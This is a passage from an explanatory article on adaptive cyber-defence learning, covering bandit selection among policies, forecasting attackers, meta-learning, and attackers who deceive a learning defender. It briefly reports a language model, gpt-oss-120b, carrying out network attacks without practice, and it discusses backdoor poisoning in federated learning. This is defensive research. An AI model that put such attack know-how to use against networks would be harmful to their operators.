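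The language model, gpt-oss-120b, needed no practice on any of the networks and typically finished its successful attacks in about 28 steps. Lukáš and colleagues did not test it against a defender, but a defence that takes dozens of episodes to adapt would be at a disadvantage against an attacker that needs no practice.

### Choosing among prepared policies

A defender can prepare several complete policies and choose among them instead of updating a policy during an attack. In the two-server game where the defender can split the guards, a sensible set would be guarding A, guarding B, and splitting the guards between them.

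Choosing among the prepared policies is then a bandit problem with one arm for each policy. With N policies and K episodes, standard algorithms keep external regret down to order √(K N log N), however often the attacker changes tactics. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per episode, the average regret per episode after 1,000 episodes is about 0.09 with five policies and 0.68 with a hundred, ignoring constants. The exponential bound of the combination lock does not apply, because regret is now measured against the best of a few prepared policies rather than the best of all policies.

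This approach also limits the defender's losses. If every policy in the set loses at most 0.6 per episode whatever the attacker does, a defender who switches among them between episodes also loses at most 0.6 per episode. A gradient step can produce an untested policy, which might lose more.

But the defender can't do better than the best policy in its set, and a new attack may defeat every policy in it. The winning CAGE 2 entry chose between two specialists, and it did badly when King and colleagues merely slowed the attack scripts. Low external regret also doesn't guarantee a good result against an attacker who adapts.

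### Updating a forecast of the attacker

In conjectural online learning, the defender starts with an explicit conjecture about how the attacker behaves. The defender plans a best response to that conjecture, compares the attacker's next moves with the moves it expected, and revises the conjecture.

Suppose the defender in the two-server game thinks the attacker hits A on either 80 per cent or 20 per cent of days. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, three hits on A in a row make the 80 per cent hypothesis 64 times as likely as the other. The defender's forecast adjusts quickly because there are only two kinds of attacker to distinguish.

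A defender who assumes the attacker never changes can also become too confident. After 1,000 days with 800 hits on A, an attacker who switched to B would have to hit it 600 days in a row before the defender considered the two kinds of attacker equally likely. If the defender instead allows a 1 per cent chance each day that the attacker has switched kinds, three hits on B after a long run of hits on A make B the more likely target.

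The hypotheses a defender considers limit how accurate its forecast can be. If the attacker picks its target based on where the defender was yesterday, neither hypothesis describes the attacker, and the defender will keep revising a forecast that is never right. The conjecture therefore has to include how the attacker reacts to the defender. An attacker who can reproduce the forecast can also predict the defender's moves, unless the defender randomises.

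### Stationarity one level up

The meta-learning objective allows attacks to differ but draws them all from a single distribution Q. The attacker therefore doesn't have to be stationary, as long as Q is. Li and colleagues suggest building Q from every attack method on record, weighted by how often each has occurred.

Attackers can change how often each kind of attack occurs. In the results above, meta-learning limited the single backdoor to a success rate of 1.4 per cent and the distributed backdoor to 28.4 per cent. If nine in ten backdoor attacks have been of the single kind, the average success rate is about 4 per cent. Once attackers learn which kind works better, they will all use the distributed one, and the average will rise to 28.4 per cent even though no one has invented a new attack.

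A designer could optimise for the worst case over attack types instead of the average, which would be a form of robust planning and equally cautious. Even then, the defence would cover only the types on the list. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (Farooq and Zhu, 2026) describes how mobile networks are moving from dedicated hardware to software from many suppliers, with open interfaces between the parts. Each new interface is a possible route for an attack, so the list can go out of date when the network changes as well as when attackers do.

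### An attacker who changes faster than the defender learns

Even if every attack comes from Q, adaptation takes time. Suppose the attacker in the two-server game changes its target every m days. After each change, the defender guards the wrong server for d days before it notices, losing 1 per day. It then returns to its starting point, p = ½, and collects data for n days, losing 0.5 per day on average. After that it guards the right server until the next change. Its average loss is

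(d + n/2) / m per day, if m is at least d + n.

A defender who tosses a coin every day loses an average of 0.5 per day, so adapting is worthwhile only if m is greater than 2d + n. With d = 5 and n = 10, an adapting defender loses 0.10 per day if the attacker changes every 100 days, 0.5 if it changes every 20 days, and 0.67 if it changes every 15 days. In the last case, the defender would do better to toss a coin.

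Meta-learning reduces n, the time needed to learn a new response. It does not reduce d unless the training also includes changes of attacker mid-run. Li and colleagues' defender adapts at most once per run, over 50 or 100 rounds. If the attacker changes method after that, the defender keeps the settings chosen for the old method.

### Teaching the defender the wrong lesson

An attacker who knows the update rule can exploit it. Suppose the attacker hits A while the defender collects data. The update moves the defender from p = ½ to p = 1, and the attacker then hits B every day. The defender now loses one point per day, twice what it would lose if it had stayed at p = ½.

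The meta-Stackelberg equilibrium doesn't clearly prevent this. Li and colleagues assume that an adaptive attack depends only on the current state of the model. Their algorithm also trains the attacker against an adapted defence that stays fixed while the attacker learns, so the attacker can't discover that behaving differently during data collection would have produced a weaker defence. In practice, an attacker in federated learning may be able to discover this, because malicious clients supply some of the data the defender learns from.

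A defender can reduce the damage a deceptive attacker does by limiting the size of its own updates. If the defender in the two-server game can never move more than 0.1 from p = ½, a deceptive attacker can make it lose at most 0.6 per day, but the limit also makes it lose 0.4 instead of nothing against an honest attacker with one target. In this game, any reduction in the defender's loss against a predictable attacker raises its possible loss against a deceptive one by the same amount.

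### Damage during adaptation

The meta-learning objective counts only the return after the update. A policy can therefore score well in training even if it does badly while it collects the data, which may partly explain why the unadapted policy did so poorly on the photographs.

Practising against a new attacker does no harm in a simulator, but on a live network the defender may reach a state it cannot recover from before it has finished adapting. If each of the 150 practice episodes that MAML used carried a 1 per cent risk of permanent damage, the chance of completing them all without such damage would be about 22 per cent. Farooq and Zhu warn that even an interruption of milliseconds can be catastrophic for applications that need extremely reliable connections.

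Mistakes are easier to undo in federated learning, because a server that has kept earlier versions of the model can restore one. But clients can leave at any time, and the server sends them the current model when they do. A client that leaves while the defender is still adapting may take a model with a working backdoor, and the server cannot repair that copy later.

Designers could make the outer loop count losses during data collection as well as afterwards. The resulting meta-policy would probably experiment less and adapt more slowly. It would learn to avoid only the damage that the simulator includes.
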